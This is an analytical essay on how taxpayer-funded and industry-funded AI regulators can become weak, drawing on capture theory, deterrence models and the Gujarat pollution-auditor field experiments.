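# Taxpayer-funded AI regulation and the risk of weak, light-touch regulators

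## How regulators are paid and how they become weak

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) check how companies build and release AI systems, and can demand changes when a system breaks the rules. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. To check a frontier developer's work, a regulator needs access to its models, sometimes before release, and engineers whom the developer would also like to hire. Who should pay for this became a practical question in the United States in July 2026, when the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body and, within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

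The argument for funding a regulator through taxes is that it then does not depend on the companies for its income. It may still be weak, because politicians underfund it or tell it to be lenient, or because the industry influences it by means other than its budget. How serious this risk is depends on what "weak" means and on who controls the money, which is often not the party that supplies it.

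### Who pays and who sets the budget

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency from general tax revenue, usually for a year at a time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US markets in futures, options and swaps, is funded this way. It has asked Congress for $410 million for fiscal 2027, $45 million more than the year before, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). Congress decides the amount. It can also use the budget to require or forbid particular activities, including writing rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2017) explains. The CFTC also shares a total with the other agencies in its spending bill, so an amendment that cuts its budget frees money for another agency without raising that total.

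An industry fee, or levy, is a compulsory charge on regulated companies that pays for their regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, receives no money from Congress. About 94% of its income comes from charges on the banks, and the Comptroller alone decides how to spend it, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works in much the same way. It put its funding requirement for 2026/27 at £788.9 million, consulted firms on the rates and must report its spending to the Treasury (FCA, 2026). It refused a trade body's request to postpone a rise in minimum fees.

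Fees do not always give a regulator control over its budget, though. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects fees from the markets it oversees, but Congress largely sets its total and the SEC then adjusts the fees to match, so control of its budget is closer to the CFTC's than to the OCC's. Orrick's *CRS report on CFPB budget and funding structure receives update* (2025) noted that the SEC and the CFTC are the only US financial regulators that need Congress's regular approval for their budgets. Fee-payers can sometimes leave, too, which gives a regulator some reason to keep them content. Under the rules the OCC (2025) published, banks that quit the federal system early in a half-year get back half of that period's charge, and they pay nothing afterwards.

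A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects revenue of $1,623 million, about two-thirds of it from regulatory fees that depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered representatives. FINRA's board approves the budget and any fee increase. Ten board members come from the broker-dealers it regulates, although governors who represent the public must outnumber them. In March 2026 FINRA returned $100 million to the firms after collecting more than it expected. It leaves fines out of its budget planning so that it never needs them to cover its spending. The FCA, by contrast, used £72.4 million of retained penalties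 to lower this year's fees.

A company can also pay an auditor directly, without a public body setting the budget. The company picks the auditor, agrees a price with it, and can choose a different one next time. Credit ratings are a familiar example, since the firm that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and add that the arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

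The OECD's *Financial resources* reports a 2021 survey of 57 economic regulators, in sectors such as energy, water and transport. Half were funded by fees alone, 28% by the state budget alone and 22% by both. Nine in ten had their budgets set annually, which the OECD believes leaves room for undue influence because passing political demands have more effect on budgets that cover a short period. Most regulators of every type said they had enough money, but those with mixed funding were the most likely to report a shortage, at 41%. That is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that mixed funding combines the advantages of taxes and fees.

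Companies also don't always want to fund their regulators. The White House wants user fees to cover the CFTC's entire budget, but the futures industry's trade association opposes this. Its chief executive told Roll Call that the fees would be a tax on hedging and that he wanted the CFTC to be well funded through appropriations.

### Four kinds of weakness

The weakness outsiders usually notice is under-enforcement, when a regulator fails to detect or punish breaches of existing rules. The CFTC, for example, could plausibly bring fewer cases next year, because Digital Today reports that its enforcement lawyers in Chicago have gone from 20 to none. A drop in cases could have at least three different causes.

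The CFTC might lack capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, access and legal powers that a regulator can use. Its chairman told a House committee that headcount had fallen by more than 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Requests Budget Increase, Defends Enforcement Record*. Senator Adam Schiff, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*, did not expect Congress to pay for more staff. The cause might instead be light-touch regulation, a deliberate policy of few rules, few inspections and rare penalties that relies on companies' own controls. It might also be regulatory capture, where the industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. The firms may also have behaved better, in which case nothing has failed, and counting cases can't show which of these explanations is right.

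The OCC also expects to lose about a fifth of its staff, but a shortage of money cannot explain the cut. It expects 2,767 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal 2026, down from 3,482 the year before. It entered the year with roughly $1.76 billion in unspent balances, more than it spends in a year, and no appropriations committee can cut its budget. The OCC lists "reducing regulatory burden" first among its four priorities, and the President appoints the Comptroller. Most likely, a lighter touch was the administration's policy and the OCC's independent income did not prevent it. Two agencies under one administration are too few to test funding methods, but they are enough to discredit the idea that industry fees alone insulate a regulator from politics.

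A lack of capacity, a policy of leniency and capture need different remedies. More money can repair a lack of capacity, but it will do little about a policy of leniency, which an elected government may be entitled to choose. Rules against conflicts of interest address capture but don't help an agency that cannot afford engineers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues stress in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that a policy failure in which companies played no part is not capture, however bad the result.

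One weakness can lead to another. A regulator without enough experts may let a company's own employees or contractors do checks for it, which is called delegation. It may also recruit from the industry and later lose the same people to it, a pattern known as the revolving door. A government may also choose a light touch because companies lobbied for it. This last case is the hardest to classify, so it is where a careful definition of capture is most useful.

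### What counts as capture

Several writers on AI policy have borrowed their definition of regulatory capture from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Capture occurs when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, whether in the law itself or in how officials apply it. The shift must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A rule that benefits an industry is not enough to show capture, since the benefit could be an accident, an official's mistake or the by-product of a good rule.

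Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the regulation, or to replace both the policy and the agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this in simple terms. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the value lost to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Without capture, the policy is worth having if

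$$B - K \geq \eta$$

and capture is strong once

$$B - K - C < \eta.$$

If the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and the threshold zero, capture that destroys 30 is weak and capture that destroys 70 is strong. The strength of capture depends on how much the public loses, so an agency could serve an industry wholeheartedly and still count as weakly captured. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture quite rare. If they are right, governments should usually repair captured agencies rather than abolish them.

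Before using the word at all, Carpenter and Moss want three things from a researcher:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- evidence that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Motive alone is not proof. They compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

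Few of the well-known cases of regulatory capture pass this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is a prediction by an interested party and contains no evidence of what the commission did. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band. This suited the existing stations, but it also suited listeners and manufacturers, and a chapter in the book finds essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, as the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there the evidence of intent and action falls short.

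This is a demanding test, and its designers admit that it may lead them to miss real cases. This matters most for what they call cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. Cultural capture can count if companies set out to cause it, but not if officials simply absorbed the industry's outlook over years of shared meetings, even though the public may lose just as much. The test therefore suits a historian assigning blame better than a legislature designing an agency, because a legislature can guard against influence without proving that anyone intended it. An article in ProMarket argues that agencies should be on guard even where capture is weak.

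A regulator can also be so cautious that it blocks useful products, and the people those products would have helped may never know what they missed. Sometimes established companies want this. Carpenter and Moss distinguish entry-barrier capture, in which incumbents use rules to keep rivals out, from corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. They think corrosive capture has been the more plausible worry in recent decades. In arguments about AI, however, "capture" often has the older, entry-barrier meaning. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators use it for incumbents who back strict requirements, such as licences, to shut out newcomers. But officials can also be too cautious without any industry influence, because they fear blame for approving something harmful, so calling a strict licensing rule capture requires the same three-part proof.

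AI makes most of this harder. Von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that almost all the expertise a regulator needs is inside the companies it would regulate. Those companies are few and influential, and they can spend far more on research than a regulator can. They also pay more than the public sector, which makes specialists hard for a regulator to recruit and harder to keep. The technology changes faster than officials can study it, so what a regulator learns soon goes out of date. Access to the models is largely voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues describe companies granting it at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Tax funding removes a regulator's financial dependence on the companies, but the regulator still relies on them for the facts it needs to judge them.

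### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a regulator with certain incentives would go easy on companies, and which changes to those incentives would help, but not how many real regulators have them. Field experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can, for example, change who pays an auditor and compare the resulting reports. But nobody can randomly assign funding systems to national regulators, so experiments reveal more about inspectors and auditors than about ministers or legislatures.

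Statistical studies deal with real agencies over many years, but they are weak evidence of what a regulation was meant to do. The economist George Stigler, whose work in the 1970s founded much of this field, held that researchers should deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss side with another economist, Roger Noll, who answered that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. One study they cite found that US workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on Southern industries, and concluded that the rules were a predatory device. The pattern may well have been real, but it is not evidence of who intended it.

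Histories of single agencies can supply evidence that the numbers lack, such as letters, dates and occasionally a plain statement of intent. But they are a skewed sample, because historians are drawn to spectacular failures and write less about agencies that quietly did their job. Even a notorious failure can have mixed causes. Moss and Carpenter cite research which found that voters and legislators, as well as the oil industry, had pushed the US offshore-drilling regulator in a pro-industry direction.

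Interviews can reveal things that never enter public records. Wei and colleagues chose them for that reason, interviewing 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 and excluding anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Such interviews are good evidence of how informed outsiders believe companies influence policy, but they don't reliably show how much policy changed as a result. The record of AI regulators themselves, such as the European Union's AI Office, is the most direct evidence, but it is also by far the shortest. An absence of fines after a few months of enforcement could have many explanations.

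## Theories of why regulators go easy on industry

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Most economic theories of weak regulation build on *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group stands to gain enough from a successful campaign to have a reason to help pay for it, while each member of a very large group gains little and can share in the result without contributing. In regulation, the small group is usually the industry. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers would beat consumers. Producers have enough at stake to learn the issues, and they can pay for lobbying, election campaigns and jobs for former officials.

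Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the example of the quotas that then limited American oil imports. He estimated that they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, roughly half what the public lost. Stigler thought that voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but democracies hardly ever hold one. People elect representatives to decide hundreds of questions at once, and few voters will study oil policy to save $25. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to finance a rival. Most of the people whom those favours would have slightly harmed never notice, so they don't reward the politician with their votes.

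Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. He left out lenient enforcement because he was mainly explaining how industries obtain rules that help them. But the imbalance that lets them obtain such rules can also produce leniency. A company that escapes an expensive safety test keeps all the savings, while the extra risk is spread thinly over everyone else.

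Stigler tested the theory on truck weights. By the early 1930s every state limited them, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, stood to gain from strict limits. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long, so trucks threatened the railroads less, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is reasonable support for the theory, although a state that cared only about its road surfaces would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, with more than half of its coefficients statistically insignificant.

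In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman explained why an industry seldom gets everything it wants. Suppose a politician sets the price *p* that an industry may charge. Political support *M* falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, but rises with the industry's profit *π*, because the industry shows its gratitude. The politician gets the most support where

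$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi}{dp} = 0.$$

Profit stops rising at the price a monopolist would choose, so the last small increase up to that price wins the politician almost no support from the industry but still loses consumers' votes. The politician therefore sets a lower price. Much the same should hold for safety rules. A politician has little reason to abolish a test that costs companies very little if abolishing it would alarm voters. In this theory capture is normally partial, and its extent depends on how well each side can organise.

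### Regulators who can hide what they know

Olson, Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated government as one body that trades favours for support. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) separates the legislature from the agency. It has three players: a company that knows its own costs, an agency that may discover them, and a Congress that knows only what the agency reports. If Congress doesn't know that a company is efficient, it has to pay the company as though it might be inefficient, and an efficient company keeps the difference.

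The agency investigates and either finds the truth or finds nothing. It can't invent evidence, but if it finds the truth it can hide it and tell Congress that the search failed. The company will pay for that silence, though not necessarily in cash. It could offer an official a future job, or friendship, or simply refrain from criticising the agency in public. Such payments are wasteful, since bribery is illegal and an official may value a job offer or a dinner at less than it costs the company. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the company $1 + λ. If *s*₁ is the agency's income when it reports what it found, *s*₀ its income when it claims to have found nothing, and Φ the profit the company keeps if Congress stays ignorant, the agency will be honest only if

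$$(1+\lambda)(s_1 - s_0) \geq \Phi.$$

If silence is worth €50 million to the company, and it must spend €5 for every €1 of value that reaches the agency (λ = 4), the reward for honesty must be at least €10 million. Officials on a flat salary earn the same whatever they report, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero, and the condition fails whenever the company has anything at stake. In practice, professional pride and promotion also reward honesty, and some officials would refuse at any price, but a legislature that pays a fixed salary is relying on those motives.

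In the model, Congress can also make silence less valuable by reimbursing more of the company's costs. This leaves less profit to protect but also gives the company less reason to become efficient. The company ends up with less profit than if it could not influence the agency at all. Alternatively, Congress can be willing to do without an inefficient company altogether, so that an efficient one gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient.

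In this model, a group's influence depends on what it wants as well as on how much it can spend. The agency can only offer to withhold information from Congress, so only groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance have a reason to influence it. Laffont and Tirole give the example of people living near a factory whose pollution rises with its output. Output is lower when Congress is uninformed, so the residents and the company both want the agency to keep quiet, and their pressures add up. If the issue is how much pollution the factory should clean up, the residents want Congress to know the truth, so in the model they have no influence over the agency. People who want a company's safety failures exposed would have no influence for the same reason.

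Laffont and Tirole's model describes the pricing of a monopoly's output, so it cannot show how often safety regulators hide their findings. It also assumes that Congress wants what is best for society, which they call an oversimplification. But its structure, in which an agency reports to a legislature that knows less and cannot check its work, also applies to safety regulation.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a company may prefer to influence officials with the prospect of a well-paid job rather than a hidden bribe. Officials can see the company hiring their predecessors, so they know that it rewards leniency. Banning such jobs completely is usually less efficient than deciding whether to allow them based on what the official reported. This matters for AI because a regulator that bars its engineers from returning to industry may struggle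 to hire any.

### Shared background and status

An industry doesn't need to pay regulators who already agree with it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three ways regulators may come to agree without weighing the arguments. They are more inclined to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they consider above them socially, economically or intellectually (status), and people in their social networks (relationships). An investment bank's lawyer could have all three advantages if she went to the same law school as an official, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the official's children.

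The evidence for identity and status comes mainly from experiments. People sorted into groups at random or by a trivial trait tend to trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted their own platoon more than others, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, participants offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was in effect random. These effects are real, but the participants were not regulators deciding whether to punish a company after months of argument. It is reasonable to guess that the same biases affect regulators, but nobody knows how strongly.

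Kwak's main case is American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the OCC, a federal bank regulator, proposed a rule classing late fees as interest, which meant Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and Citibank won, although twenty-five states had supported the cardholder. The OCC's position was defensible, since sparing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper. Kwak thinks cultural influence matters most in disputes like this one, where officials can side with the industry in good conscience. Before 2010 none of the four main federal agencies that supervised banks had consumer protection as its main job, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. In 2010, when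 a new consumer agency's staff visited a large financial institution, a man from the institution's bank regulator told an executive "No, I'm one of you" after being mistaken for one of the visitors.

The Environmental Protection Agency attracts people with strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain why many observers do not regard it as captured. If so, who an agency hires could matter as much as how much it pays them. An AI regulator staffed largely by former employees of frontier developers would have the expertise it needs but would also share much of the developers' outlook.

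Cultural capture is hard to prove. The OCC was funded by charges on national banks, so a wish to please them would explain its rule as well as cultural capture does, and so would an honest reading of the statute. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies and proposes 33 kinds of behaviour that researchers could look for. Future studies could measure these behaviours, but the list does not yet show how much cultural capture there is.

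### What funding changes

Theorists of regulation mostly ignored the regulator's own budget. *Regulatory Finance in Alternative Models of Regulation*, an article in the *European Journal of Political Economy*, addresses this gap by treating the regulator's cost as part of the theory. It compares the effects of funding the regulator through general-fund appropriations and through special charges on the regulated activity.

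Olson's argument suggests one difference between funding a regulator through taxes and funding it through fees. Suppose an AI regulator costs €100 million a year. If the European Union's roughly 450 million residents pay for it through taxes, it costs each of them about 22 cents, and nobody will organise a campaign over that. If ten developers pay for it through fees, each pays €10 million, and all ten have a reason to dispute the number of inspectors. Fees therefore give companies a reason to lobby over the agency's size as well as its rules. Tax funding removes this motive, but it also leaves the budget with few defenders, because nobody gains enough from one more inspector to fight for the post.

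The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, argues that earmarking a tax for a purpose can also improve spending decisions by making people more aware of what that purpose costs. It sets three conditions: the tax must be a genuine payment for the benefits, it must determine how much the government spends, and taxpayers must be able to follow the money. The SEC's fees would fail the second condition, because Congress largely sets the budget and the fees are adjusted to match.

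When legislators fund a regulator through appropriations, a company can go to them instead of the regulator. Laffont and Tirole note that it can offer them campaign contributions and the votes of its employees, shareholders, suppliers and the towns where it has plants. The legislators can then cut the agency's budget or forbid it to spend money on a particular investigation. In the model, the agency's chance of discovering the truth depends on its budget for investigations. Suppose a cut reduces that chance from 60% to 30%, all else equal. A company with €50 million at stake then escapes discovery 70% of the time instead of 40%, so its expected gain rises from €20 million to €35 million. No official has hidden anything, and to an outsider the agency just looks short of capacity.

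Fee funding is most dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. Kwak's worst example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings institutions until Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. The office seems to have openly courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look healthier than it was.

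The two dangers look the same once they enter Laffont and Tirole's condition. Let *L* be the income an agency loses if it offends a company. The condition for honesty becomes

$$(1+\lambda)(s_1 - L - s_0) \geq \Phi.$$

*L* is the lost fees if a company leaves, or the cut in the appropriation if it stays and persuades legislators to punish the agency. When *s*₁ and *s*₀ are equal, the left-hand side is now negative, so the legislature would have to make up the loss before any reward for honesty took effect. The calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because officials may care less about their agency's budget than about their own pay. But it suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether a regulator's decisions can put it at risk. A compulsory levy that no company could escape would make *L* small, provided legislators did not reset it every year, and so would an appropriation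 fixed for several years.

A completely secure income creates a different problem, because it gives a regulator no reason to work hard. Laffont and Tirole's solution depends on a Congress that can reward an agency for supplying information, but any legislature that can reward an agency can also punish it. No method of funding removes this trade-off between security and incentives. Lawmakers can only shift the balance, for example by guaranteeing the agency's total budget while keeping control of appointments and audits.

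Marette and Crespi (2005) model how best to pay for monitoring when some companies may cheat. They find that if some companies will break the rules, penalties should cover the agency's costs, with other money added as monitoring becomes more expensive. If all companies will comply, a fixed fee per company works best, supplemented by general taxes as monitoring costs rise. Checking frontier AI models is expensive, so their results favor giving an AI regulator more than one source of income. But relying on penalties would distort enforcement, because an agency that needs fines to pay its staff has a reason to find violations. FINRA avoids this problem by keeping fines out of its budget planning.

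### When a fine deters

A weak regulator matters mainly because of how companies respond to it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they gain from an offence with what they expect it to cost them. On this view, a company that cares only about money will comply if

$$q \times f > g,$$

where *q* is the chance of a penalty, *f* its size and *g* the gain from cheating.

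A hypothetical AI developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by skipping a safety test. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, which for this developer is €600 million. It will run the test if the chance of the full fine is above 50/600, or 8.3%. If fines in practice are a tenth of the maximum, the developer risks only €60 million, and the chance must exceed 50/60, or 83%. If fines are below €50 million, skipping the test would save the developer money even if the regulator caught and fined every offender.

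The chance of a fine, *q*, is the chance that the regulator detects an offence multiplied by the chance that it then imposes a fine. Suppose the regulator has enough engineers to detect half of all skipped tests. If it always imposes the maximum fine, it needs to fine only about one in six of the companies it catches. If it imposes a tenth of the maximum, it cannot deter this developer, because even fining every company it catches makes *q* only 50%. At that rate, the average fine would have to be above €100 million. Light-touch enforcement can therefore undermine the work of a well-funded inspectorate, and a high maximum fine won't help an agency that detects almost no offences.

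Larger fines also give companies more reason to pay for an official's silence, which Becker's rule leaves out. A developer that expects a €600 million fine if an official reports a finding would pay up to that much to prevent the report. If the developer still has to spend €5 for every €1 the official receives, the reward for honesty would have to rise from €10 million to €120 million, and no civil service pays that. High fines therefore work best if several people see each finding or the regulator has to publish it, because the company would then have to win over many more people.

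The example is too simple in other ways. A company that skips a test may lose customers or face lawsuits. If exposure cost the developer another €200 million, a fine of €60 million would deter it once the chance of being caught passed about 19%. But skipping the test could gain the developer far more than the price of the test, because it might release a model weeks before a rival. Managers may misjudge the odds of being caught, particularly with a new regulator that has no record of fines, and they may have left the company before any penalty arrives.

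Some harms are too large for any fine to cover. If a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion released a model that contributed to a €100 billion disaster, it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Its managers would therefore have no financial reason to care about damage beyond what the company could pay. A regulator worried about such cases has to check models before the harm occurs, which takes staff and access to the models more than a high maximum fine.

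### Does capture theory explain too much?

Stigler's best-known claim was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Critics object that the claim predicts far too much capture and cannot explain why governments impose strict rules on powerful industries. An article in ProMarket calls it false, "even a kind of fairy tale", but says there would be much less to object to if Stigler had written "in some important cases" instead of "as a rule". In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and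 the evidence for it.

Later events also counted against two of Stigler's examples. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938, and that the number of licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while freight grew enormously. By the end of 1980 Congress had opened both industries to competition, even though airlines and truckers were the kind of organised producers that, in his theory, should have been able to stop it.

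Stigler acknowledged that some regulation burdens industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and said his theory could explain these cases too. Peltzman's version makes this more plausible, because in it an industry loses ground whenever consumers or rival industries become better organised. But researchers can nearly always find a better-organised group after the event, so the theory fits any outcome unless they measure each side's strength beforehand.

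Others reply that strict rules often suit large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's observation that the trials American regulators require are far easier for established drug companies to afford than for small innovators, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he expects laws written for a particular technology to protect those companies from competitors. This is a fair warning, but it makes the original objection harder to answer, because if lenient and strict rules are both signs of capture, no rule could count as evidence against capture. Unequal costs also don't show that a rule is bad. Peltzman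 accepts that rules which hinder competition may on balance improve health or safety, and ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

Laffont and Tirole have the better answer, because their theory also implies where capture should be weak. It predicts that regulators will go easy when a company has a lot at stake, only one agency can see the evidence, and honest officials earn no more than silent ones. It predicts that they will be stricter when outsiders can check the evidence, or when regulators' income does not depend on the company. The theory would be wrong about why regulators keep quiet if inspectors reported just as many violations when the company chose and paid them as when someone else did.

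## Field experiments with inspectors and auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that prediction fairly directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

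### Auditors the plant did not choose

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, dissatisfied with the board's inspections, ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board. The court barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years running, and made those that file a false report liable to lose their licence. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and plants shopped around. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

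The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen by lottery, four things changed:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
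- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for airborne particles, and 7% as exceeding it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings actually met the standard, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as meeting it.

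The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not hired it than at one that had. Because the firms were the same and only their terms of work differed, the improvement cannot be explained by honest firms replacing dishonest ones or by shared background and outlook.

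About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear from the board. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

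The experiment had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so it cannot show how much of this was due to who paid. The researchers doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if the plant can still pick a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Two comparisons, neither randomised, suggest that checking auditors and rewarding accuracy accounted for much of the effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whom the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that were still paying them directly.

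Research funds paid for the pool, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether taxes or an industry levy should fund one. Auditors would have had the same incentives either way, but plants could have disputed their bills under a levy.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. But they measured only two years, and warn that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The board was also unusually cooperative, and a captured regulator might never have agreed to find out how many of its audits were false. The board approved the changes and had people on the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders.

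### More visits from the public inspector

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) also tested the board's own inspections, which plants neither pay for nor arrange. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, half of them in the group with extra inspections (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018). The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from.

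Inspectors cited plants in the extra-visit group for violations twice as often as plants in the comparison group, but the board penalised them no more often. In the final survey, 61% of readings in the comparison group met the standard. The extra visits raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Readings at several times the limit did not become noticeably less common.

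The board often penalised extreme violators, so Duflo and colleagues, in *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, reject the explanation that it was too weak, or too friendly with industry, to punish anyone. In one case, the board inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but the board ordered a second closure in May, apparently because it found the equipment inadequate. It let the plant reopen in June after a change to the production process. Most cases ended much sooner, and the board took no further action at about 83% of the points where it could have taken a case further.

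The extra visits achieved little because they were assigned at random and mostly reached plants whose violations were too mild for the board to punish. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In terms of Becker's rule, doubling the visits hardly changed the chance of a penalty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it deserves less confidence than the small effect of the extra visits, which they measured directly.

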